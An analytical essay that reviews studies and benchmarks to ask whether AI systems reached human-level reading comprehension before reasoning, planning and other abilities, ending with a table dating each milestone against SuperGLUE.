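The linguist Evelina Leivada and her colleagues have argued that models fail at much simpler things. In a 2023 study, they asked models whether sentences were grammatical, and the models often gave wrong or changing answers. Jennifer Hu and colleagues objected that a person can speak perfectly well without being good at judging grammar. They instead compared the probabilities that models gave to grammatical and ungrammatical versions of the same sentences. By that measure, the models agreed closely with people. Leivada's group replied that this held models to a different standard, because people had been asked for judgments, not probabilities.

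Both objections are partly right. A model's probabilities are better evidence of what it has learned about grammar, but its answers better show what it can do with that knowledge. Testing comprehension as defined here requires answers.

The group then avoided the dispute about grammar by asking about meaning. In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2023) gave seven models and 400 people short descriptions such as "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and asked whether Mary had deceived Lucy. Each model answered the 40 questions three times freely and three times with an instruction to use one word, for 240 answers per model.

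The seven models together did no better than chance. The best model, GPT-4, got 83 percent right. The researchers' statistical analysis implies that a typical person got about 96 percent right on a typical question. People also changed their answers less often than the models did when asked the same question again.

C depends on the best system, so the average of seven models is the wrong figure for dating it. GPT-4 was clearly below the level C requires on these questions. Dentella and colleagues also compared it with the best people, and note that 51 of the 400 made no mistakes. That is only about one in eight, so a perfect score is too strict a standard for human-level comprehension.

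The answer key may also have disadvantaged cautious models. In one question, Steve hugs Molly and Molly kisses Donna, and the correct answer to whether anyone kissed Molly is "no", although the description doesn't strictly rule it out. People naturally assume that the description mentions every relevant kiss, but a model might reply that there isn't enough information. Half of the questions have "no" as the correct answer, and most of those seem to depend on this assumption. The scoring was lenient toward evasive answers that contained no clear error, so the effect on the models' scores may have been small.

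Caution can't explain every mistake. When Google's Gemini was told that John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, it answered that it was impossible to know whether anyone had read to Franck. That is a plain failure to understand an easy sentence. Still, Dentella and colleagues go too far when they suggest that models lack some basic mechanism for combining the meanings of words, because GPT-4's score of 83 percent would then be hard to explain. They tested the models between December 2023 and February 2024, so their results don't show whether the leading models of 2026 make the same mistakes. The experiment would be easy to repeat, since it requires only 240 answers per model.

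### What a convincing test would need

These problems suggest four conditions for a good test of broad comprehension. The first is that neither the text nor any discussion of it is in the training data, and that the model cannot look it up.

The test should also ask the same question in several ways and include small changes in wording that reverse the answer. It should check for consistency across tasks as well. A model that can say why a character lied should be able to summarize the scene without leaving out the lie, reject a false retelling, and predict what the character will do if someone finds out.

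Finally, the test needs a human baseline from ordinary readers who get the same text, questions and scoring as the model, and similar access to the text while they answer. This matters especially when the scoring is strict. If credit for a scene requires eight correct answers, a reader who gets each one right 95 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, will earn credit for only about 66 percent of scenes (0.95⁸). Without a human score for comparison, a model with the same result might seem to understand very little.

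The table shows how some existing tests compare.

| Test | Unseen material | Varied wording | Consistency across tasks | Matched human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | No | Little | No | Partly: few items, low pay |
| NoCha | Mostly: recent novels | Partly: true and false pairs | No | Partly: six books |
| SagaScale | Partly: removes questions answerable without the book | No | No | No |
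| Zaranis and colleagues' films | Partly: older films with few reviews | Partly: true and false pairs | No | Mostly: viewers answered from memory |
| Kosinski's false-belief stories | Yes, when new | Yes: eight versions | Partly | Partly: children in other studies |
| Mancoridis and colleagues | Partly: some recent poems | Little | Yes | No |
| Dentella and colleagues | Probably, when new | Little: mostly repetition | No | Yes |

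None of these tests meets all four conditions, and those with the strongest controls mostly use very short texts. Even a test that met all four on English novels would cover only part of broad comprehension.

Someone could build a better test by combining existing methods. It would use new books, as NoCha does, and ask about each important scene in several versions and through several tasks. Having ten people read each of thirty novels, at ten hours per reading, would take 3,000 hours. At $20 an hour, that is $60,000, plus the cost of writing the questions. The testers would need new novels for each new generation of models.

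## How comprehension relates to reasoning and planning

Even a perfect reading test would show only when AI reaches human-level comprehension. The claim that comprehension comes before planning compares that date with the date for planning. That comparison makes sense only if the two are distinct abilities, so that a machine could have one before the other.

### People who lose language

Aphasia is a loss of language caused by brain damage, often a stroke. *Large Language Models* (2023) cites evidence that people with aphasia can have trouble with the rules of language and still compose music, solve logic puzzles and work out what other people are thinking. In 2005 the neuropsychologist Rosemary Varley and her colleagues tested three men with severe aphasia. The men could not reliably tell from a sentence like "The lion killed the man" who had killed whom, but they could still do arithmetic,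 including subtraction, where swapping the two numbers also changes the answer.

This shows that reasoning can survive without much language, but the claim that AI masters comprehension first needs evidence that comprehension can exist without planning. There is some evidence of this in people. In 1991 Tim Shallice and Paul Burgess described three patients with damage to the front of the brain who did well on intelligence tests. When the patients were sent to a shopping street with a list of simple errands and a few rules, they broke rules and left errands undone much more often than healthy people did. They resemble an AI system that understands text well but loses track of a project after a few days.

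*The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate brain mechanisms in adults do not show that language and thought develop separately. Varley's patients had learned arithmetic while they could still speak. Language may also influence kinds of thinking that tests of people with aphasia don't cover. The objection matters for machines because they have to acquire these abilities, and the patients show only that one ability can continue without the other, not which can be acquired first.

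### Formal and functional competence

*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum, 2023) uses the evidence from neuroscience to distinguish two kinds of linguistic competence. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns. It covers sounds, word forms, sentence structure and word meanings, according to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025). Functional competence is the ability to understand and use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, keeping track of a situation, and working out what people intend.

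Mahowald and colleagues found that language models had surprisingly good formal competence, but that their functional competence was patchy and often depended on special training or on connecting them to other programs.

Comprehension requires both formal and functional competence. Formal competence is mostly enough to tell who rowed in "Anna rowed to the bank", but the sentence about the sisters and the car keys takes some functional competence, and the widow's letters require it almost throughout. A model with only formal competence has therefore not mastered comprehension, so although its weakness in reasoning looks like support for the ordering claim, it doesn't show that comprehension came first.

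A model can also be good at logic but miss what a speaker implies. *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models and 313 people on short scenes in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one scene, Mary has said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€," but the lawn is still unmowed. Logically, Paul might have got the money for some other reason, but people concluded that he hadn't in more than 88 percent of such cases.

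In another scene, Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven," and John is not hungry. Whether there is pizza presumably doesn't depend on John's hunger, so the researchers counted "yes" as the right answer to whether there is pizza in the oven. People gave the expected answer to such questions 57 percent of the time.

Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, kept to strict logic and usually missed both implications. Eight others treated "if" as "only if" everywhere, which is correct in the lawn example but not in the pizza example. One of these, Meta's Llama 3.3, got 97 percent of questions like the lawn example right, but only 17 percent of those like the pizza example. Reasoning models did no better overall than the others.

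The scoring makes it doubtful that these are failures of comprehension, which would count against the ordering claim because GPT-5 is a strong reasoner. Many people also gave the "wrong" answer about the pizza, and the question asked what was true "based on what Mary says". A model that replies that it can't tell from Mary's words is being cautious, as GPT-4 was in Strachan's stories about hurtful remarks. Llama 3.3 also had the highest overall score, although it is older and weaker than GPT-5. The test may therefore measure how a model usually interprets "if" more than how much it can understand.

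### What factor analysis does

If comprehension and reasoning are separate abilities in models, some models should be good at one and poor at the other. Researchers look for such patterns with factor analysis, which assumes that a few hidden abilities, called factors, produce the scores on many tests:

score of model i on test j = Σₖ (loading of test j on factor k × model i's level of factor k) + error

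A test's loading on a factor is how strongly the test depends on that factor. Suppose questions about a story have a loading of 0.9 on comprehension and 0.1 on reasoning, and Model A is one standard deviation above average in comprehension and one below in reasoning. Ignoring error, Model A's score is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1), or 0.8 standard deviations above average.

The table does the same for four invented models. The numbers in brackets are each test's loadings or each model's levels, with comprehension first and reasoning second.

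| Test | Model A (+1, −1) | Model B (−1, +1) | Model C (+1, +1) | Model D (−1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions (0.9, 0.1) | 0.8 | −0.8 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Summaries (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Detective puzzles (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Arithmetic (0.1, 0.9) | −0.8 | 0.8 | 1.0 | −1.0 |

In practice researchers know only the scores, and a program estimates the loadings and levels that best reproduce them. It would need two factors for all four models, because A and B are good at different things. If researchers had tested only C and D, one factor would explain every score, even though the tests would still depend on the same two abilities. The result therefore depends on which models the analysis includes, not only on how the abilities are related.

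### Three factors in 29 models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and text prediction, explained 82 percent of the variation between models. A test with questions about books and film scripts had a loading of 0.86 on comprehension and −0.05 on reasoning. A test of school mathematics had a loading of 0.04 on comprehension and 0.96 on reasoning.

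Comprehension and reasoning had a correlation of 0.51, where 1 would mean they rose and fell together exactly. With so few models, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7, but any value in that range would mean the two were related and still separable.

Scores on common-sense tests mostly correlated with comprehension, which somewhat supports Russell's decision to group language and common sense in his list of missing breakthroughs. Text prediction correlated less with comprehension than forecasts based on loss would suggest. For example, GPT-NeoX and BLOOM were the best at predicting text but slightly below average in comprehension.

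The evidence for a separate reasoning factor is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on two closely related models. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.58 and 3.11 on the factor, and no other model scored above 1.04. Together they account for nearly four-fifths of the variance in the reasoning scores, so without them the results might have been quite different. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and that the three factors fitted the data rather poorly, although a second statistical method gave similar results.

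### One dominant factor

Other researchers have found that a single factor explains most of the differences between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found one general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto) used principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation. For 77 models trained only to predict text, the first component captured nearly 80 percent of the variation. The second was much smaller and mainly reflected mathematics and programming.

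Ruan and colleagues could also predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from ordinary benchmark scores, using only the results of weaker models. Programming ability was particularly useful for this. At least for the systems of that period, success at acting over several steps was related to the abilities that simpler tests measure.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component captures about half of the variation in the index's data. A weaker second component favors models that are good at acting as agents but worse at interpreting images and at advanced mathematics. An Epoch employee recognized this odd combination as a description of Anthropic's Claude.

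Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component. In the "deep" explanation, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate but improve together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve them all at once. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either case. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as weak evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and this had not made its models exceptional at mathematics.

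Neither explanation reveals much about comprehension, because the benchmarks with the most weight in Epoch's analysis mainly cover science, mathematics, programming and games. A separate comprehension factor can't show up in an analysis if hardly any of the tests are about reading.

Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, argues that the general factor has weakened. On four benchmarks, the first component captured 92 percent of the variation among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64 percent among four models released after reasoning models appeared. With four models and four tests, even unrelated scores would give a first component of roughly 60 percent on average, so the drop could be due to chance. Krakauer also says the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

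### Why a correlation does not give an order

Among children between 4 and 14, those with bigger feet tend to know more words, because feet and vocabulary both grow with age. We can't infer from this correlation whether children reach adult shoe size before they reach an adult vocabulary.

The same goes for models. Suppose one underlying ability, g, determines both reading and planning. Reading reaches human level when g is 3 and planning when g is 6. If g rises by 1.5 a year, then

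P − C = (6 − 3) / 1.5 = 2 years.

Models would rank in the same order on both tests, even though comprehension would reach human level two years earlier. If planning instead reached human level at a g of 2, it would come before comprehension, and the rankings would stay the same. One dominant factor is therefore compatible with comprehension coming before planning or after it.

Finding two factors also would not show which ability AI masters first. Developers could release Model B from the table, which reasons well but reads badly, years before Model A.

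The spread in the models' release dates also inflates the correlations. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories, but it notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Even unrelated abilities would correlate somewhat if both improved over time.

The factor studies are more useful for thinking about what happens after AI masters comprehension. If the deep explanation is right, planning should follow without special effort as models improve, which is close to Bostrom's "very short step". If the contingent explanation is right, comprehension could stay ahead of planning until developers found it worthwhile to train models to plan.

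### A blocks problem in two vocabularies

Planning tests can show more directly whether a model understands a problem without being able to solve it. *PlanBench* (2022) uses problems about stacking blocks. A hand moves one block at a time and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. If a red block is on a blue one and the goal is to reverse them, a person can easily see that the hand should put the red block on the table and then put the blue one on top of it.

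A second version keeps the rules but disguises the words. The actions are called "Attack" (pick up a block from the table), "Succumb" (put a block down on the table), "Feast" (lift a block off another) and "Overcome" (put a block on another). A block with nothing on it has "Province", one on the table has "Planet", and one in the hand has "Pain". "Harmony" means that the hand is empty. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) uses a prompt in which, for instance, attacking an object requires Province, Planet and Harmony, and gives the object Pain.

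If "craves" means "is on", the goal is now for blue to crave red. The solution is the same as before:

| Plain version | Disguised version | What makes the step possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lift red off blue | Feast red from blue | Red craves blue and has Province; there is Harmony |
| Put red on the table | Succumb red | Red has Pain |
| Pick up blue | Attack blue | Blue has Province and Planet; there is Harmony |
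| Put blue on red | Overcome blue from red | Blue has Pain; red has Province |

Early models did badly at planning. GPT-4 failed most of PlanBench's block-stacking tests. It did best when it only had to handle a goal stated in a different way, which is closer to comprehension than to planning. On disguised versions of the block problems, models before o1 solved only a few percent.

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, changed this. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that it solved 97.8 percent of 600 plain problems with three to five blocks. Karthik Valmeekam, who led the work on PlanBench, had earlier given such problems to 50 people, and 39 found a valid plan. But o1-preview solved only 52.8 percent of the disguised problems, and 37.3 percent when the new names were random. Its score on the plain problems also fell quickly as they got harder.

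A model that understood the rules and could plan with them should have done better on the disguised version. Some of the drop may still come from reading errors, since it is hard to keep track of what "Province" means. Researchers could distinguish reading errors from planning errors with the same kind of check as for the cake recipe, by asking the model after each step which facts are now true.

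The plain scores also show how much the ordering claim depends on the choice of tests. On NoCha, the test of claims about novels, o1-preview had the best score but still got about a third of the pairs wrong. A plan for five blocks is much easier than a week-long project, and probably easier than following a novel, so these two results alone don't show that planning came before comprehension.

### Old problems in new words

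Lappin (2026) reviews evidence on language and planning in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* and concludes that models are much stronger in language. One of Lappin's examples is the sentence "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are for his car." A reader has to match "holds" with "man" and "are" with "keys". In 2022, researchers found that several models did worse than chance on sentences like this. Andrew Lampinen then pointed out that people in such experiments had received instructions, while the models had not. When given two example sentences first, even a fairly small model did at least as well as people.

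For planning, Lappin relies on a 2025 study of three optimization problems, such as packing a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit. The researchers reworded the textbook versions as everyday situations. The performance of GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 dropped quickly as the number of items increased, even when they could pass the problem to a solver. A simple program that always picks the option that looks best at the moment did as well as most of the models, or better.

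Lappin takes this as evidence that models recognize patterns rather than reason generally. The study is too limited to support that conclusion about current systems. Neither model was a reasoning model, and nobody gave the problems to people, who would probably also struggle to find the best solution as the number of items grew. The study's results do fit Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal and functional competence, which Lappin broadly accepts. He adds that models handle even formal tasks differently from people, perhaps because models can retain far more of what they have read.

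### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025) argued that reasoning models break down once a puzzle becomes complex enough. One of its puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so 3 disks need 7 moves and 10 disks need 1,023. The models had to write out every move, and they began to fail at seven or eight disks.

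*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that this tested how long an answer a model could write. In its preliminary tests, several of the same models nearly always succeeded in writing a short program that would print the 32,767-move solution for 15 disks, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. It also pointed out that some of the original river-crossing puzzles were impossible. Under the rules, six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that holds three, so any solution a model gave would have been wrong.

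The objection about impossible puzzles is clearly right, but the objection about length explains only part of the Hanoi results. At ten tokens a move, the solution for eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens, which these models could easily write. *The Illusion of Thinking* reports that the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 with eight disks, and within roughly the first 100 moves with ten. The researchers also removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks to address the concern about length.

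Occasional slips don't fully explain the pattern either. If a model made a random mistake once every 40 moves, it would complete the 31 moves for five disks less than half the time (0.975³¹ ≈ 0.46), so failures should have been common well before seven disks.

But the program for 15 disks is not good evidence of planning, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming textbooks and its solution probably appeared many times in the models' training data. The dispute mostly shows that a model can give a correct method for solving a puzzle and still lose track of the steps while carrying it out. According to the reply, each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule, so a much shorter problem with real choices at each step can be harder.

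### Long corridors

Sokoban is a video game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can easily get a box stuck. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduced it to a straight corridor, 5 to 100 squares long, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and one box between them. The only sensible plan is to keep going in the same direction. The models received the map as typed characters and had to give exactly the right number of moves.

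The three reasoning models, including a small version of GPT-5, did well on short corridors but much worse when the solution took more than 25 to 30 moves. Monti and colleagues attribute this to small errors that add up, as in the earlier example of a task with 200 steps. A model with a 2 percent chance of losing count at each square would succeed about 60 percent of the time in a corridor of 25 squares, but about 13 percent of the time in a corridor of 100.

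The researchers then let the small GPT-5 model describe the corridor in a formal planning language and pass that description to a program that finds the best plan. This helped only modestly. The model made formal errors just seven times in 320 attempts. More often, it gave the program a valid description of a corridor with the wrong length, so the program solved the wrong problem.

Monti and colleagues suggest in their summary that models have a basic limit on how far ahead they can plan, but their analysis points to trouble with counting instead. A corridor with no turns involves hardly any choices, and the model still misread the map when another program did the planning. Most people would say that someone who miscounts a row of identical marks has understood the instructions, so this is at most a borderline failure of comprehension. Ordinary Sokoban, with its dead ends, is a better test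 of planning. Monti and colleagues cite an earlier result in which o1-preview solved only about 10 to 12 percent of such puzzles by itself.

### Using information that is already there

Haznitrama and colleagues also compared people and models on a memory game. The player opens boxes to find a token, which then moves to a box that has not held it before. People found it hardest to remember which boxes they had tried. When they could see the full history, the eleven participants scored about 0.98 out of 1. Models always had the full history, but several scored close to zero on the harder version when they saw the boxes only as an image. In one comparison, GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when the researchers added a text description.

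On the text versions of this game and two other psychological tests, the best models did at least as well as the people. So a model that seems unable to plan from a picture may plan well when given the same information in words. Eleven people is a small sample, but the difference between GPT-5's two scores doesn't depend on their results.

*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys other cases in which a model has the information it needs but uses it poorly. Older information interferes with newer updates much more in models than in people. A model that has read both Monday's plan and Tuesday's correction might therefore still follow Monday's plan, like the system in our first example. The survey also reports that newer models solve many standard tests of inferring what other people believe, but still have trouble acting coherently on that understanding.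 The survey collects failures, so it gives little idea of how often they happen. Many of the studies it covers tested models that are now several generations old.

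## Which ability came first: dating the milestones

A model that reads Monday's plan and Tuesday's correction but still follows Monday's plan seems to read better than it acts. To find out whether machines in general learned to read first, we need to measure comprehension's lead time, which runs from the date comprehension first meets a human standard to the date another ability first meets a comparable one.

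Suppose one machine first reads leases as well as a letting agent in March 2022, and another first negotiates them as well as an agent in September 2024. The lead time is two and a half years, but people who agree about every test result can still disagree about which two dates to use.

### Choices that move the dates

The date when AI matched human reading comprehension depends most on the choice of reading test. Systems passed the human score on SQuAD in January 2018, and on SuperGLUE's short passages three years later. Nobody seems to have published a result that matches ordinary readers on NoCha, which tests whether claims about whole novels are true.

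It also matters which people set the standard. Chess programs could beat most amateurs long before one beat the world champion in 1997.

A third choice is what success rate to require. A system that finishes a job half the time is much less useful than one that finishes it 19 times in 20, and the date when systems reach the lower rate is a poor guide to when they will reach the higher one.

Finally, we have to decide whether specialized systems count. DeBERTa was trained separately on each SuperGLUE task, while the general-purpose ChatGPT was still behind people on some of those tasks two years later.

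### Puzzles without words

The fairest test of another ability would not depend on reading. A set of puzzles that the computer scientist François Chollet published in 2019 comes close. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the solver has to work out the unstated rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues described a harder version in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). In one of its puzzles, the solver has to crop the picture to a frame, resize some colored shapes and fit them into holes of the same shape.

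The puzzles require no language and almost no knowledge. They mainly test whether someone can find a new rule from a few examples. That only partly involves planning, although in some puzzles the position of each object depends on where the previous one went.

Chollet and colleagues tested 407 people in a conference room, paying each of them $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session plus $5 for every puzzle solved. People solved 62 percent of everything they tried, including puzzles the researchers later dropped. For the puzzles they kept, the figure was 66 percent counting each test grid separately and 75 percent counting by puzzle.

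*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on LessWrong, argues that even the lowest of these is too high. The 75 percent mostly reflects easy training puzzles. On average, about 4.8 people solved each of the 120 puzzles used to score AI systems, which is 53 percent if nine people tried each one. Between two and ten people tried each puzzle, so the true figure could be somewhat different. The post also points out that people could earn more by skipping hard puzzles.

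The researchers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved at least in part. This does not guarantee that most people can solve them. If one person in nine can solve a puzzle and nine people try it, the chance that two or more succeed is

1 − (8/9)⁹ − 9 × (1/9) × (8/9)⁸ ≈ 0.26

so about a quarter of such puzzles would get through.

### From SuperGLUE to ARC-AGI-2

Google's T5 + Meena passed the human score on SuperGLUE on January 5, 2021, a day before DeBERTa did, according to Endicott in *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*. A note to *DeBERTa* (2020) dates the first pass to December, but a difference of a few days doesn't matter here.

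In May 2025, the best systems solved 3 percent of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. On December 5, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, reported a verified 54 percent for a system from the company Poetiq, which had built a program around Google's Gemini 3 Pro to check and revise its answers. With 53 percent as the human average, the lead time is

December 5, 2025 − January 5, 2021 = 4 years and 11 months.

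Later that month, The Decoder's *The ARC benchmarks fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reported that Poetiq had scored 75 percent on the public puzzles with GPT-5.2, and gave the human average as 60 percent. On the private puzzles, AI Stats' *ARC-AGI-2* lists 69 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, and 77 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro two weeks later. So a human average of 60 or 66 percent gives a lead of five years and one month, and an average of 75 percent adds only two weeks.

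The dispute about the human average therefore hardly matters. Even a standard of 95 percent, well above the average person, only moves the date to September 2026, when GPT-6 reached it according to ARC Prize's *Results*. (The LessWrong post predicted that no system would ever score above 95 percent. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8 in November.)

A lead time might only show that someone wrote the reading test first, but that isn't a serious problem here because models did poorly on both tests when they came out. The best model scored nearly 20 points below people on SuperGLUE, as VentureBeat reported in *AI models from Microsoft and Google already surpass human performance*, and models could hardly do ARC-AGI-2 at all.

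A bigger problem is that Chollet and colleagues wanted puzzles that were easy for people and hard for AI, so the date is probably late for reasoning in general. On the original puzzles, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76 percent in December 2024 at about $200 per puzzle, and 88 percent at about $20,000. Online workers had averaged 64 percent on a public set of similar puzzles. Using the December 2024 date would shorten the lead to about four years.

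### Starting from whole novels

SuperGLUE's passages are short, but the claim that comprehension came first is about broad comprehension. If we instead date comprehension from when models could understand whole novels, most or all of its lead over other abilities disappears.

The best NoCha score known in February 2025 was 67.4 percent of pairs, compared with roughly 95 percent for human readers. If a stronger model reached the readers' level immediately afterwards, comprehension came about ten months before success on ARC-AGI-2's new puzzles. If we accept Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on SagaScale as good enough, although that test has no human score, comprehension dates from June 2025 and its lead is six months. If no model had matched ordinary readers of novels by December 2026, success on the new puzzles came first by at least a year.

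The leading models of late 2026 may well have reached the readers' level, but no one has tested them. We therefore don't know which ability came first, though a fairly cheap experiment could settle it.

These figures may be unfair to comprehension because ordinary readers make few mistakes about a novel they have just read. A machine has to be right nearly all the time to match them, but it can match the average puzzle solver while failing almost half the puzzles. If we require 95 percent on both tests, the puzzle date moves to September 2026, and comprehension could lead by as much as 19 months or still come after puzzle solving.

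### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, tests something closer to planning and independent action. The player enters an unfamiliar game and has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on which levels the player completes and how many actions they take relative to a human baseline.

Models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43 percent for GPT-5.5 and 0.18 percent for Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 percent in July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent two weeks later.

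By September, the result depended heavily on the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. The Standard harness can carry forward notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the Standard harness and 99.9 percent with the adapter.

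TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with the adapter, Astra scored 96.7 percent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to be keeping track of what the model has already worked out, which is also what goes wrong in the week-long project.

The gap remained at the end of the year. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported in December that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with the adapter and 70.3 percent without it. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best Standard score, 81.2 percent.

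It isn't obvious which harness is fairer. The Standard harness seems to handicap models by not letting them remember their reasoning from one move to the next, as people do. But it treats every company's model alike, which matters more when comparing models.

The human standard is also unclear. ARC Prize's human entry on the *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* scored 95.3 percent on the public games, but that score represents the best human play. Ordinary players did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that two of twelve people finished every level of one game, and nine of thirteen finished another. Astra passed the best human play in September 2026 with the adapter, but no model had done so by December with the Standard harness. The date would be earlier if the standard were an average player.

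### Long jobs at a computer

METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do unaided, measures them by the length of task they can complete. It has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases. When t equals h, that probability is one half, so h is the model's 50 percent time horizon.

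In early 2025, METR found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour at 50 percent success and about 15 minutes at 80 percent, which corresponds to a β of 1. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put GPT-5 at 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes. A correction in March lowered recent values by up to a fifth. METR's figures are about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

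METR considers values of h above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. This seriously limits what its data can show about the ordering claim, whose typical example is a week-long project. If h were 16 hours and β still 1, a model would complete a 40-hour task 29 percent of the time, since 1/(1 + 40/16) ≈ 0.29. But this estimate extrapolates beyond METR's reliable range, and METR's tasks don't involve working with four colleagues who change their minds.

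Claude Opus 4.6 met the standard of 50 percent success on eight-hour tasks in February 2026, five years and one month after the SuperGLUE milestone. If β is 1, 80 percent success on tasks of that length would require a 50 percent horizon of 32 hours, which METR's tasks cannot reliably measure.

Computer use is even harder to date. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday work with ordinary programs, at about 40 minutes per task. People completed about 72 percent of the tasks in the original OSWorld, but the two figures can't be compared because the versions use different tasks. The result shows that models can do a lot of this work, but not when they began to do it as well as people.

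### Mathematics before novels

Mathematics gives better evidence against the claim that comprehension comes before other general abilities, because the same general-purpose models can take both mathematics and comprehension tests.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was much better than most people at mathematics but worse than most readers at following a novel. It solved about 45 percent of the problems in a competition for the best high school mathematicians in the United States, where most adults would solve very few. It also got a third of NoCha's pairs wrong, which few people who had read the books would do.

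In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They read the problems in ordinary English, so they must have understood them. But an Olympiad problem is a few sentences long and its author tries to leave nothing implied, so it requires far less comprehension than a novel.

Research mathematics followed within about a year, if the companies are right. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* says that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved an open conjecture, although it did badly on ARC-AGI-3's simple games. Faisal repeats reports that OpenAI produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and that a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, but an article about a puzzle competition is poor evidence for the latter. Until other mathematicians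 have checked such results, we can't date the ability with any confidence.

Machines became good at finding proofs before anyone had shown that they could follow a novel. This does not strictly refute the ordering claim, because mathematics is not one of the three abilities in its formal version. But it undermines one of the main reasons for believing the claim, which is that reading should not need the long search through unwritten possibilities that finding a proof requires.

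### The dates together

The last column shows the time from January 2021, when systems passed the human score on SuperGLUE. A negative number means the other ability came first.

| Ability | Human standard | Date met | Time after SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | World champion | May 1997 | −23 years 8 months |
| Go | Top professional | March 2016 | −4 years 10 months |
| Short texts | Paid workers on SuperGLUE | January 2021 | 0 |
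| Competition mathematics | Olympiad gold medal | July 2025 | 4 years 6 months |
| New puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Average person, 53–75% | December 2025 to February 2026 | 4 years 11 months to 5 years 1 month |
| Software tasks | Eight hours of skilled work, 50% success | February 2026 | 5 years 1 month |
| New games (ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness) | Best human play, 95.3% on public games | September 2026 | 5 years 8 months |
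| New games (ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness) | Same | Not by December 2026; best score 81.2% | At least 5 years 11 months |
| Research mathematics | Professional mathematicians | Claimed in 2026 | Uncertain |
| Computer use (OSWorld 2.0) | No matched score | 72.6% in September 2026 | Unknown |
| Whole novels (NoCha) | Readers, about 95% of pairs | No known pass; 67.4% by February 2025 | More than 4 years |
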